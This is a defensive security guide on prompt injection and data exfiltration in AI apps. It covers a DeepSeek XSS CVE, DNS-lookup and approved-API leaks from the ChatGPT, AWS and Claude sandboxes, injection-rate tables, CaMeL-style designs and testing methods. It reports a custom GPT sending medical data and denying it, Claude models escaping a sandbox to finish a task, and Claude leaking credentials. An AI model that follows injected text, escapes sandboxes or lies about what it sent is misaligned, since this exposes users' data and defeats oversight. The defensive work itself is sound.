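DeepSeek's chat application can run web pages that its model writes. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) lists this as XSS, because JavaScript ran on the domain run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com. CISA added a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, which assumes a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. However, the entry is marked "disputed", with a note that some third parties consider the behaviour intended. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) shows an earlier score of 9.8 and lists no fix from DeepSeek.

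A domain for running generated pages has to run scripts, so a script running there is not enough to show a flaw. What matters is what the script can reach:

| What to check | Would indicate a flaw | Would indicate safe, intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies and storage | The domain holds login data, or one user's page can read another's | The domain holds no login data, and each page has its own storage |
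| Messages | The chat page displays HTML or runs prompts that the frame sends | The chat page accepts only harmless values, such as the frame's height |
| Network access | A page containing private data can contact outside servers | The page can't contact outside servers |

Because deepseeksvc.com is a separate domain, the browser doesn't send it cookies for deepseek.com, and a script there can't read the chat page's local storage, from which Rehberger's earlier attack took a session token. The CVE record has no information on the new domain's messages, its network access, or whether it had login cookies of its own.

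DeepSeek's previous arrangement was riskier. In January 2025, iownrena reported in *DOM-Based XSS Vulnerability Disclosure* that a page on cdn.deepseek.com would run HTML sent to it in a message from any website, much like the old CAPTCHA in ShadowPrompt. The page was on a subdomain of DeepSeek's main site, so SameSite cookies gave no protection against a script running there. Such a script could also read any cookie set for the whole domain without the HttpOnly flag. iownrena lists the flaw as resolved.

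The new domain may have been part of the fix. ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2025), an automated scan from 26 October, gives the domain's age as 243 days, which would mean DeepSeek registered it in late February. MITRE had reserved the CVE number on 7 February, so the original complaint may have concerned the older address.

The record doesn't show an account takeover on the new domain, though a score of 8.8 would suit one. It is therefore more reasonable to treat the entry as an unproven flaw than as a severe one. A tester could settle this with a generated page that lists the cookies and storage it can read, sends messages to the chat page and tries to load an image from the tester's server.

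### Name lookups from a machine with no internet access

ChatGPT runs Python in a container that blocks direct connections to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how private text still got out in the host names that the container looked up.

In one demonstration, the researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results, it sent the user's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server without asking for approval. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, it said it had not. Replies to the lookups could also carry commands back to the container, which gave the researchers remote control of it. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

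BeyondTrust (2026) found the same route out of AgentCore Code Interpreter, an AWS service that runs code for customers' agents. AWS had advertised the service's "Sandbox" mode as completely isolated. The researchers' tool put up to 60 encoded characters into each lookup, or 45 characters of ordinary English text, so a 300-word email would take about 40 lookups at six characters a word.

BeyondTrust reported this to AWS in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November but withdrew it, and in December decided to change its documentation instead. It explained that the mode allowed lookups so that code could reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS blocked this route in April.

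### Uploads to an approved service

In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by Rehberger, reported a faster way to get data out of Claude's code environment. The default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed access to Anthropic's own API. Hidden instructions in a document made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it through that API with the attacker's key, as in the attack on Claude Cowork described earlier. One upload could carry 30 megabytes, which would take more than 600,000 name lookups by BeyondTrust's method.

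Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, treating it as a matter of model safety. Five days later it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. The route still worked in January 2026, when PromptArmor used it against Cowork. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that the method also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injection better than the smaller model in the main demonstration.

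Anthropic has since added a proxy to Cowork's VM that rejects any request to Anthropic's API without the VM's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy is inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. That location makes it weaker than an outside check, since code that took full control of the VM might be able to disable the proxy. Anthropic describes this fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether Claude's original code environment has the same protection.

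### Breaking a sandbox or using a permitted exit

Code breaks a sandbox when it does something the sandbox's rules forbid, usually because the software enforcing them has a bug, which a patch can fix. Code uses a permitted exit when it makes a request that the rules allow, but in a way their author didn't expect. The exit stays open until someone changes the rules.

Most of the documented attacks used access that the isolation was configured to allow. The attacks on ChatGPT and AWS used permitted lookups, and those on Claude's code environment and Cowork used an approved domain. In the four Open WebUI flaws, the browser correctly enforced the permissions that the frames had. By contrast, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports two failures in the network sandbox of Anthropic's coding agent. One of them, CVE-2025-66479, made the sandbox allow all outgoing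 traffic under a setting that should have blocked it. Anthropic fixed this flaw in November 2025.

In total, eight of these cases used a permitted exit and two broke the sandbox. The true proportions may differ, because these are only the published cases and a permitted exit is easier to find than a flaw in a VM. Anthropic's experience supports this pattern, since its VM software and gVisor have been dependable while its own filter for approved domains failed. But Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and it doesn't explain how they did so.

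Vendors can easily dismiss permitted exits because the software is working as designed. AWS called the lookups intended functionality, and Anthropic at first ruled its upload problem out of scope for security reports. A better test is whether the exit lets an attacker receive data that the user expected to stay inside.

### Setting up the frame and the machine

For generated pages:

1. Give each page a fresh origin. A sandboxed frame without `allow-same-origin` does this automatically. The server should also send the sandbox setting in the page's CSP, which still applies if someone opens the page in its own tab. Google warns that some browsers may run sandboxed content in the same process as the application, where certain attacks can read its memory. A separate subdomain for each page gives stronger isolation and lets the page save data.
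2. Use a separate domain with no login cookies. A subdomain of the main site is not enough. Access tokens should also stay out of the page and its address.
3. Check messages in both directions. The frame should accept content only from the application's exact origin. The application should check that a message came from the particular frame it created, because every opaque origin appears as "null". It should accept only a few simple values and never run a prompt or display HTML from the frame.
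4. Block outside content with a CSP, and include any chart library in the page itself. The parent page's CSP should also limit which addresses its frames can open. Otherwise, a script could leak data by sending its own frame to the attacker's address.

For generated code:

1. Start a new machine for each session and delete it afterwards. Copy in only the files that the task needs, and keep the originals outside so that the code can't damage them.
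2. Keep credentials off the machine. If a task needs data from another service, a program outside can fetch that data and pass it in. AWS's starter kit did the opposite, with a default role that could read every stored secret in the customer's account.
3. Turn off the network, including name lookups, and install common software packages in advance. If the code must use an outside service, restrict it to the user's own account there. To test the setting, run code that looks up a name under a domain the team controls, and check whether the query arrives.

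These limits also help when the user unknowingly delivers the attack. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste text into Claude Code that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Preventing Claude Code from reading the credentials or connecting to that address would have stopped the theft.

Isolation also makes the security team's work harder, because monitoring software on the host can't see inside a VM. Anthropic lets Cowork's administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

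## Adding prompt-injection defences to the web controls

Web controls and isolation limit the damage after a model has followed an attacker's text, but they can't prevent all of it, because an assistant can also do harm through actions it is supposed to take, such as forwarding an email or recommending a software package. Prompt-injection defences act earlier. Some try to make the model ignore the attacker's text, and others structure the application so that the text can't control what the assistant does.

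In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that filters, warnings in the prompt and training make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection. They think stronger protection has to come from limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text.

### Classifiers that check text and actions

A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that labels text as suspicious or harmless. An application can run one on incoming content, such as an email or web page, before the assistant reads it, and another on each action the assistant proposes.

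An incoming classifier can stop an attack before it has any effect, but an attacker can evade it by writing something that doesn't look like an attack. In EchoLeak, the attacker did this by addressing the instructions to the email's human reader. An outgoing classifier can flag a suspicious action, such as sending a private file to a stranger, however the attacker worded the request. It is less useful when the action looks ordinary, such as installing a malicious package.

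Anthropic combines two defences in auto mode, the setting that replaces most approval requests in its agents. "Probes" inspect the results of tool calls, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions, according to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model).

Ready-made classifiers may not cover the flaw a team is worried about. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the checks in the Guardrails AI library and found that most did not apply to their eight classes of attack. The exception was a check on SQL queries.

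False alarms are the main drawback of using a classifier. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will raise two false alarms a day for an assistant that reads 200 emails a day, and the user will soon want to turn it off.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes the appearance of untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions at Microsoft:

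- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the text and tells the model to obey nothing in between.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space with a special character, so that "Lunch moved to noon" becomes "Lunch^moved^to^noon".
- **Encoding** converts the whole text to a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

Hines and colleagues used 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without defences, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when GPT-3.5 summarised the documents. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5 often misread encoded text, so they recommended encoding only for stronger models. They advised against relying on delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns the delimiter can use it too.

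These results come from 2023 models and one simple, fixed type of attack, so they are a poor guide to what spotlighting achieves now. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that inserting markers every few characters works mainly by breaking up the fragments of text that would trigger the model. The model may therefore not have learned much about who wrote the text, and Google expected the defence to be weaker in some languages.

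Spotlighting is still worth using because it takes little work. Datamarking suits emails and articles, but it can spoil program code, where spaces carry meaning.

### Training models to resist

A model's developer can train it on tasks in which a web page or tool result contains an instruction the user never gave, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. Companies that build on the model get this resistance to prompt injection without any extra work, but they can't inspect it, and it can change with the next version.

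System cards now report how well this training works. In Anthropic's browser tests, each attack gets ten attempts per scenario. The table shows results for models that reason before answering. The July figures come from the Opus 5 card and the September figures from the Claude Fable 5.1 card.

| Model and test | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
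|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5, July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Fable 5, September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Opus 5, September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, September | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

A newer or more capable model is not always more resistant. Mythos 5 was barely more resistant than the older Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in both tests. Auto mode made a much bigger difference than the choice of model.

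The Decoder compared Opus 5's result of zero with OpenAI's acknowledgement the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two are compatible because, according to the September card, Anthropic developed its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones, so nobody had adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode.

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker adapts. In the September coding tests, a new automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without probes and 12.80% with them. On Opus 5, the rates were 90.93% and 18.21%. The July card reported 0.56% for Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios, against a weaker attacker. Anthropic calls the new test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Even so, the comparison shows that the success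 rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, making Luna the most resistant. The order is reversed on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, reported in Anthropic's July card. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time on Sol, 30.4% on Terra and 43.9% on Luna.

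Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A team choosing a model should look for test results on tasks like its own, against an attacker that adapts, and with the safeguards its product will run.

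### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

An application can also assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and make sure that little follows from it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to do this:

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the user's request |
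| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A planning model has the tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Change a value that the planner uses without seeing it |
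| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as a search |

Suppose an assistant looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might open a hostile file and follow its instructions to send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, the model call that reads the hostile file can only answer whether it is an invoice. The attacker can still get that file included in the email, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

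All six designs give up some flexibility. An action selector suits a shop's help chat, which needs perhaps a dozen actions, but not an assistant that investigates software faults, which has to decide what to do next from what it has just read.

### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute design. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it combines the dual LLM design with labels, called capabilities, that stay attached to each piece of data. Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, and the calendar contains an attacker's invitation with hidden instructions to send the schedule elsewhere.

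1. **Plan.** The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has another model format the entries, and emails the result to John.
2. **Read.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the calendar and labels the data with its source.
3. **Format.** The quarantined model reads the entries, including the hidden instructions. It may obey them, but it has no tools and cannot alter the program. It can only return text.
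4. **Check and send.** Before sending the email, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The recipient came from the user's request, so the schedule goes to John.

The attacker can still change what John reads, for example by adding a false meeting or a phishing link. The email could also contain an image that leaks the day's other appointments, so CaMeL does not replace the controls on display and outgoing requests.

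The labels matter more if the user asks to send the schedule to whoever organised the noon meeting. The address comes from the calendar, where the attacker can supply it. Without labels, the program would run as planned and email the attacker. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted source, so the policy can block the email or require the user's approval first.

McHugh and colleagues report that in 2025 CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantees on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that also tests injection. An undefended system solved 84%, so CaMeL solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks. The guarantees don't cover side channels, in which information leaks through the program's behaviour instead of its output.

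*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) later reran CaMeL with other models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Much of the protection therefore came from the policies, and separating the two models was not enough on its own. The paper's own system, RANDORI, came close to perfect security while remaining about as useful as an undefended agent.

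CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the planner has to write a whole program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents that send each other messages, predicts that the design will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeLoT adds rules about the order of actions, and software can check a plan against these rules before it runs.

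Defence is harder when the user wants the assistant to obey a document. In two of the LLMbda trials without policies, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that would call whichever tool the file named, which put the file's author in control. Payment requests cause similar trouble, because a user who says "pay this bill" lets the bill determine the payee, and no label can show whether the bill is genuine. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems fail on much the same cases, and takes this as a limit of the whole approach.

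### Do firewalls, XSS filters and CSRF tokens fail?

McHugh and colleagues trust the web controls much less. In their abstract they promise benchmarks showing that firewalls, XSS filters and CSRF tokens "fail against AI-enhanced attacks", but the paper contains none. The measurements it cites are of how often models follow injected text and how well CaMeL performs. The authors also acknowledge that few studies have measured how often hybrid attacks succeed in practice. Their company sells guardrails and holds a patent on prompt-injection defences.

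Their examples support a narrower claim:

- **Firewalls.** This part of the argument is right, because a firewall that examines requests can miss a script that the model decodes later.
- **XSS filters.** Filters on user input have the same weakness. But in the paper's own diagram of the DeepSeek attack, the application displays the answer "without XSS validation". No output filter failed, because there was none.
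- **Content Security Policy.** The authors claim that CSP treats text from an AI as trusted. CSP has no such category, and a strict policy should have blocked DeepSeek's script.
- **CSRF tokens.** Their example is a ChatGPT plug-in attack in which injected text made the assistant misuse its own access. No other site forged a request from the user's browser, so the case says nothing about whether tokens work.

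The claim holds only for filters on user input, which miss what the model writes. Output encoding, CSP and database permissions don't have that weakness, because they apply after the model has produced its output.

### Six attack chains against both kinds of defence

Six of the attacks described earlier show where each kind of defence would have helped. The judgements about web controls follow from how each attack worked. The judgements about guardrails and designs are less certain because nobody has rerun most of these attacks with the defences in place.

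| Attack chain | Web control that would have broken it | Guardrail that might have broken it | Effect of a CaMeL-style design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Sanitising the answer, or a CSP that forbids inline script | A classifier that noticed the instruction to decode text | None, unless the policy also covers what the page displays |
| SearchLeak | Not running the link's prompt, sanitising while streaming, or removing Bing from the CSP | A check on addresses in the answer before the browser received them | Little, because the planner would trust the link's prompt |
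| EchoLeak | Removing the Teams relay from the CSP, or a complete filter on images | A better classifier, since the one in use missed the email | Depends on whether one model call reads both the email and the secrets |
| Tainted Memories | A CSRF token if the attack forged a write, or not running the prompt if it used a link | Marking memories as untrusted | Helps only if the planner never reads memories |
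| ShadowPrompt | Accepting messages only from the exact origin | A classifier on actions | Little, because the attacker wrote the task |
| TicketOracle | Building the address in code, or a login on the administration service | A more resistant model, since two of seven refused every time | Stops the planted review from choosing an address, but not a user who asks directly |

In every row, at least one web control breaks the attack chain whatever the model does. The guardrails might also have broken it, depending on the attacker's wording.

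Classifiers for documents, spotlighting and CaMeL all treat the user's request as trustworthy. In SearchLeak and ShadowPrompt, the attacker supplied that request, so even an excellent defence against hostile documents might never have checked it.

As the EchoLeak row shows, a hostile email can still make a quarantined call write secrets into its answer if the same call also receives the internal documents. Map-reduce would avoid this by giving each document its own call, provided that the calls can't return image addresses.

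### Why layers do not simply multiply

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic tested an early version of its browser extension against an adaptive attacker, whose attacks succeeded 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says this is still a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

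Real attempts are rarely independent. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer's graphical interface, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Independent attempts would have made success practically certain. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. An average rate combines scenarios where attacks succeed at very different rates, so repetition helps the attacker less than it would if attempts were independent.

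A low success rate offers little protection when the attacker has many targets. If an email works on 1% of assistants and the attacker sends it to 1,000 people, it will compromise ten assistants on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

By contrast, a web misconfiguration such as an approved domain that forwards data works every time once an attacker has found it. In the example of 1,000 emails, halving the model's injection rate would protect five of the ten victims, while removing the domain from the approved list would protect all ten from that route.

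Two guardrails are also worth less than their separate results suggest. If each misses 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% only when their failures are unrelated. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

An injection that works against one language model may well work against another. According to Anthropic's cards, auto mode's two layers act at different points, so an attack has to defeat both. That is a good reason to expect the layers to fail on different attacks, but it doesn't show how often the same attack defeats both.

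The September coding results offer a rough test for the probes. If the probes failed independently of the model, about the same share of successful attacks should survive them on every model. The figures below are for models that reason before answering:

| Model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
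| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks without the probes, but the probes missed most of the attacks that got through, compared with 20% on Opus 5. Multiplying Sonnet 5's attack success rate without probes by that 20% would have predicted a rate of about 4% with probes, roughly a quarter of the actual figure.

One safeguard can weaken another. To prevent people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, a classifier passes suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it answered. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks in those requests may have been easier to resist, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others. But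 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks also came after a hand-off to an older model. In Gray Swan's benchmark the hand-off made no difference, so the effect depends on the attack.

Web controls can fail together too, since a single XSS flaw on the assistant's own page can defeat a CSRF token, an origin check and an approval button. Counting the separate flaws an attacker must exploit is therefore safer than counting the products the team has installed.

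### An order of work

The web repairs should come before any large investment in guardrails, because the repairs' effect doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. Some guardrails take so little effort that there is no reason to delay them until the repairs are done.

1. **Turn on what already exists.** Enable the model provider's classifiers and add datamarking to emails and web pages. Leave every path on the data-flow map marked as open, since neither closes one.
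2. **Repair the web flaws.** Start with paths that need no click and reach private data or an administrator's account. Protect the channel for the user's own request early, because most guardrails trust it.
3. **Restrict the design for actions that are hard to undo.** Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders justify a fixed plan or an action selector. Text summaries usually don't.
4. **Choose the model and its fallback together.** Find out which model answers when a safeguard steps in, and compare injection rates for both.
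5. **Add classifiers where permitted actions could still do harm.** Run them on proposed actions as well as incoming text, and measure how often they block legitimate work.
6. **Ask the user about what remains.** Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so these requests should be few.

A team with a simple product can skip the later steps. For example, a classifier would add little protection to a help chat that picks from ten fixed actions and displays plain text. An email assistant needs nearly all the steps because it usually has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

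When a defence makes an assistant less useful, there is sometimes a reasonable compromise. An analyst who investigates phishing needs an assistant that can read hostile emails, but a classifier on incoming content would block most of them. The analyst could use a separate session with the classifier off and no tools, memory or remote content. CaMeL's slowness matters little for a report that runs overnight, but it would annoy people in a live chat, where a fixed list of actions may be a faster defence.

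Assistants that must follow instructions in documents are the hardest to protect. A coding agent asked to follow a project's set-up guide has to obey a stranger's text, so a design that forbids this makes the agent useless for the task. The application can instead run those steps on an isolated machine that has no credentials and can use the network only to fetch the packages the project needs. When an assistant is asked to pay a bill, ordinary code can take the payee and amount from the proposed payment and show them to the user beside the details from earlier bills. The user might still approve a convincing forgery, so new payees also need a spending limit or a check outside the assistant.

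## Testing an application and judging a reported attack chain

A control that looks correct in the design can still fail in the running product. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's safeguard removed the image only after the browser had requested it. A team therefore has to test the application itself, using test accounts and invented data, on systems it has permission to attack.

Testers should test each part of an attack chain before testing the whole chain. One attempt can show whether a web flaw exists, because the flaw usually behaves the same way every time. But any test that includes the model needs many attempts, since the model may follow an instruction one time and not the next.

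### Following marker text through the application

The tester starts from the data-flow map and puts a different marker in each source an outsider can influence. These sources might include an email, a review, a PDF, a customer record and the prompt parameter of a link. Each marker is harmless text, such as an invented product name, and contains no instructions. The tester then uses the application normally and searches every sink for the markers. If one turns up in an administrator's report, the tester can tell which source it came from. Markers sometimes turn up in places that aren't on the map.

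A model may drop a meaningless string from a summary, so the marker should be meaningful enough that the model is likely to keep it. The search should also cover encoded and partial versions of the marker, because the model or a tool may change the text.

Next, the tester adds harmless formatting to the markers, including an image stored on a server the tester controls. If the server receives a request, the page has an open outbound channel. The tester also places markers in private data, such as an invented login code in a test mailbox, and looks for them in the browser's network log, the servers' outgoing requests and DNS lookups.

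The assistant's answer is poor evidence of what happened, so it is safer to record the result at the sink. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian relied on a server log for TicketOracle's blind change, but for the other attacks they counted a success only if the assistant also repeated the result to the user. By that rule, a model that deleted a user without mentioning it would have counted as resisting the attack.

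### Testing the web controls without the model

For this stage, the tester replaces the model with a stub, a small program that returns whatever text the tester chooses. The tester can send requests to the assistant directly, without a stub.

| What to test | What the tester supplies | Sign of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A harmless script that changes the page's title | The title changes |
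| Display during streaming | An image element split across several fragments | The browser requests the image at any point |
| Fetching tool | The address of an internal test service, directly and through a redirect | The service logs a request |
| Record lookup | A record number from a second test account | The application returns the record |
| Read-only database tool | A statement that changes a test row, alone and after a permitted query | The row changes |
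| Memory and settings | A change sent from another origin without a valid CSRF token | The server saves the change |
| Links | A prompt in every parameter the page accepts | The prompt runs before the user sends it |

These tests are lightweight enough to run after every code change. They also find flaws that go unnoticed when the model resists an attack. Two of the seven models refused every TicketOracle attack, so someone testing either one only through the chat could have concluded that the fetching tool was safe. The flaw would have reappeared when the company switched to another model.

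### Testing the whole chain

The tester then puts the real model back and tries to get from a source to a harmful result while a test user does an ordinary task. Three open-source tools can automate much of this work:

- **Spikee**, from the security consultancy Reversec, builds sets of test prompts by combining documents, injected instructions and ways of disguising them. It suits a team testing its own application, because the team can write instructions that match the application's features.
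- **garak**, from NVIDIA, is a scanner. It sends a model many known attacks, including prompt injections, and scores the answers automatically. This is useful for a broad first check or for comparing two models.
- **PyRIT**, from Microsoft, is a toolkit for programming attacks. It can translate or encode a prompt, or let a second model write each new message in response to the last answer. It takes more work to set up, but comes closer to an attacker who adapts.

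Quarkslab noticed the live image in its client's application by running a ready-made Spikee dataset. The team found the web flaws that completed the chain during other parts of the audit. Spikee, garak and PyRIT mainly test the model's behavior, so none of them replaces a web security test.

If the chain fails with every defence on, the tester should switch the defences off one at a time in a test copy. For example, if the chain succeeds with only the CSP off, the CSP was the only defence stopping the attack, and the sanitiser that should also have stopped it needs repair.

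### How many trials are enough

Ten failed attacks may sound reassuring, but they are weak evidence. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a one-sided 95% bound, which means that at any higher success rate, *n* attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time.

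| Independent trials with no success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. At a minute each, 299 trials take about five hours, so a team can run them overnight.

If one trial succeeds, the team needs 473 trials in total to keep the bound below 1%. But the team already has a working attack at that point, so it makes more sense to close the path than to measure it more precisely.

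The bound applies only to the attack tested. Even if one wording fails 299 times, another might work half the time. Spreading the trials over many wordings tests more attacks, but the bound then applies to their average success rate, while a real attacker would use whichever wording worked best.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a change helped. With TicketOracle's stricter prompt, the planted review succeeded against Llama in all ten trials, up from six of ten. If the stricter prompt made no difference, the four failures across both sets of ten trials would still all fall in one set about 9% of the time. The amplification that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reported could therefore be chance, even if the trials were independent.

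### Why ten tries in one conversation count for less

They weren't independent, because each model received the conversation so far with every new message and could see how it had answered before.

A model might obey a certain request 20% of the time when it first sees it, then repeat that first decision for the rest of the conversation. In ten separate conversations, the chance of seeing no success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In one conversation with ten tries, it is 80%, because the first answer determines the other nine. A tester who saw no success would record "none out of ten" in both cases, but the single conversation amounts to one trial, for which the table gives an upper bound of 95%.

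Real models are probably somewhere between these extremes. Of TicketOracle's 42 results, 35 were either zero or ten out of ten. Early answers shaping later ones would produce this pattern, but so would models that firmly accept or refuse a request. Results such as seven out of ten show that the first answer did not always decide the rest. Claude's shrinking refusals suggest it was reacting to the repetition.

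Each trial should start with a new conversation, an empty memory and a restored database. Otherwise, a user deleted in the first trial can't be deleted in the second. Long conversations need a separate test, because a real attacker can keep trying. In that test, each conversation counts as one trial.

### Searching code for these flaws

If the team has the source code, it can search for some of these paths automatically with taint analysis, which marks data from outside as "tainted" and follows it through the code to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. An LLM in the middle complicates this because the data goes into a prompt and comes out as different text.

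*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Tong Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMSmith, a tool that looks for remote code execution vulnerabilities in two steps. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, it first analyses the code without running it, tracing paths from user input through the model to functions that can execute code. It then uses prompts to check whether an attacker could exploit those paths. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers.

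*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, presented by Fengyu Liu and colleagues at USENIX Security in 2025, describes AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that uses prompts as inputs. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly with different inputs and chooses new ones based on the results. The flaw described earlier, in which an application passed the model's whole answer to a template engine, comes from this study.

Newer tools cover more complicated systems. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) looks for such flaws in MCP servers and tries to exploit them. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) searches for vulnerabilities in workflows that use several tools. Checking each tool separately can miss a dangerous combination, such as a tool that reads files and another that sends messages.

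Flaws found in testing still have to be repaired. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities to measure how well LLM-based methods can fix them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tries to make models less likely to trigger flaws by changing the tool descriptions. It presents this as a complement to other defences, which seems right, because the flaw remains in the code and could still be triggered if the model does not follow the description.

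Ordinary security scanners are useful here too. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub's security advisories and found that most flaws in LLM projects belonged to established types, mainly code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data). This fits the view that attacks usually go through the model to reach an existing flaw. However, an advisory's category describes the defect in the code, so it can't show how often a model delivered the attack.

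All these tools look for dangerous operations in code. They would probably miss an expired domain on a CSP's approved list or a database role with too many permissions, because those mistakes are in the configuration.

### Reading someone else's disclosure

Teams also have to judge reported attacks on products they use. The most useful detail in a disclosure is the last event the researchers observed. In SearchLeak, that was an email's title arriving on a server. Varonis also writes that the attack "enables account takeover", which would require a further step, such as using a stolen login code on another service. That step is plausible, but Varonis did not demonstrate it.

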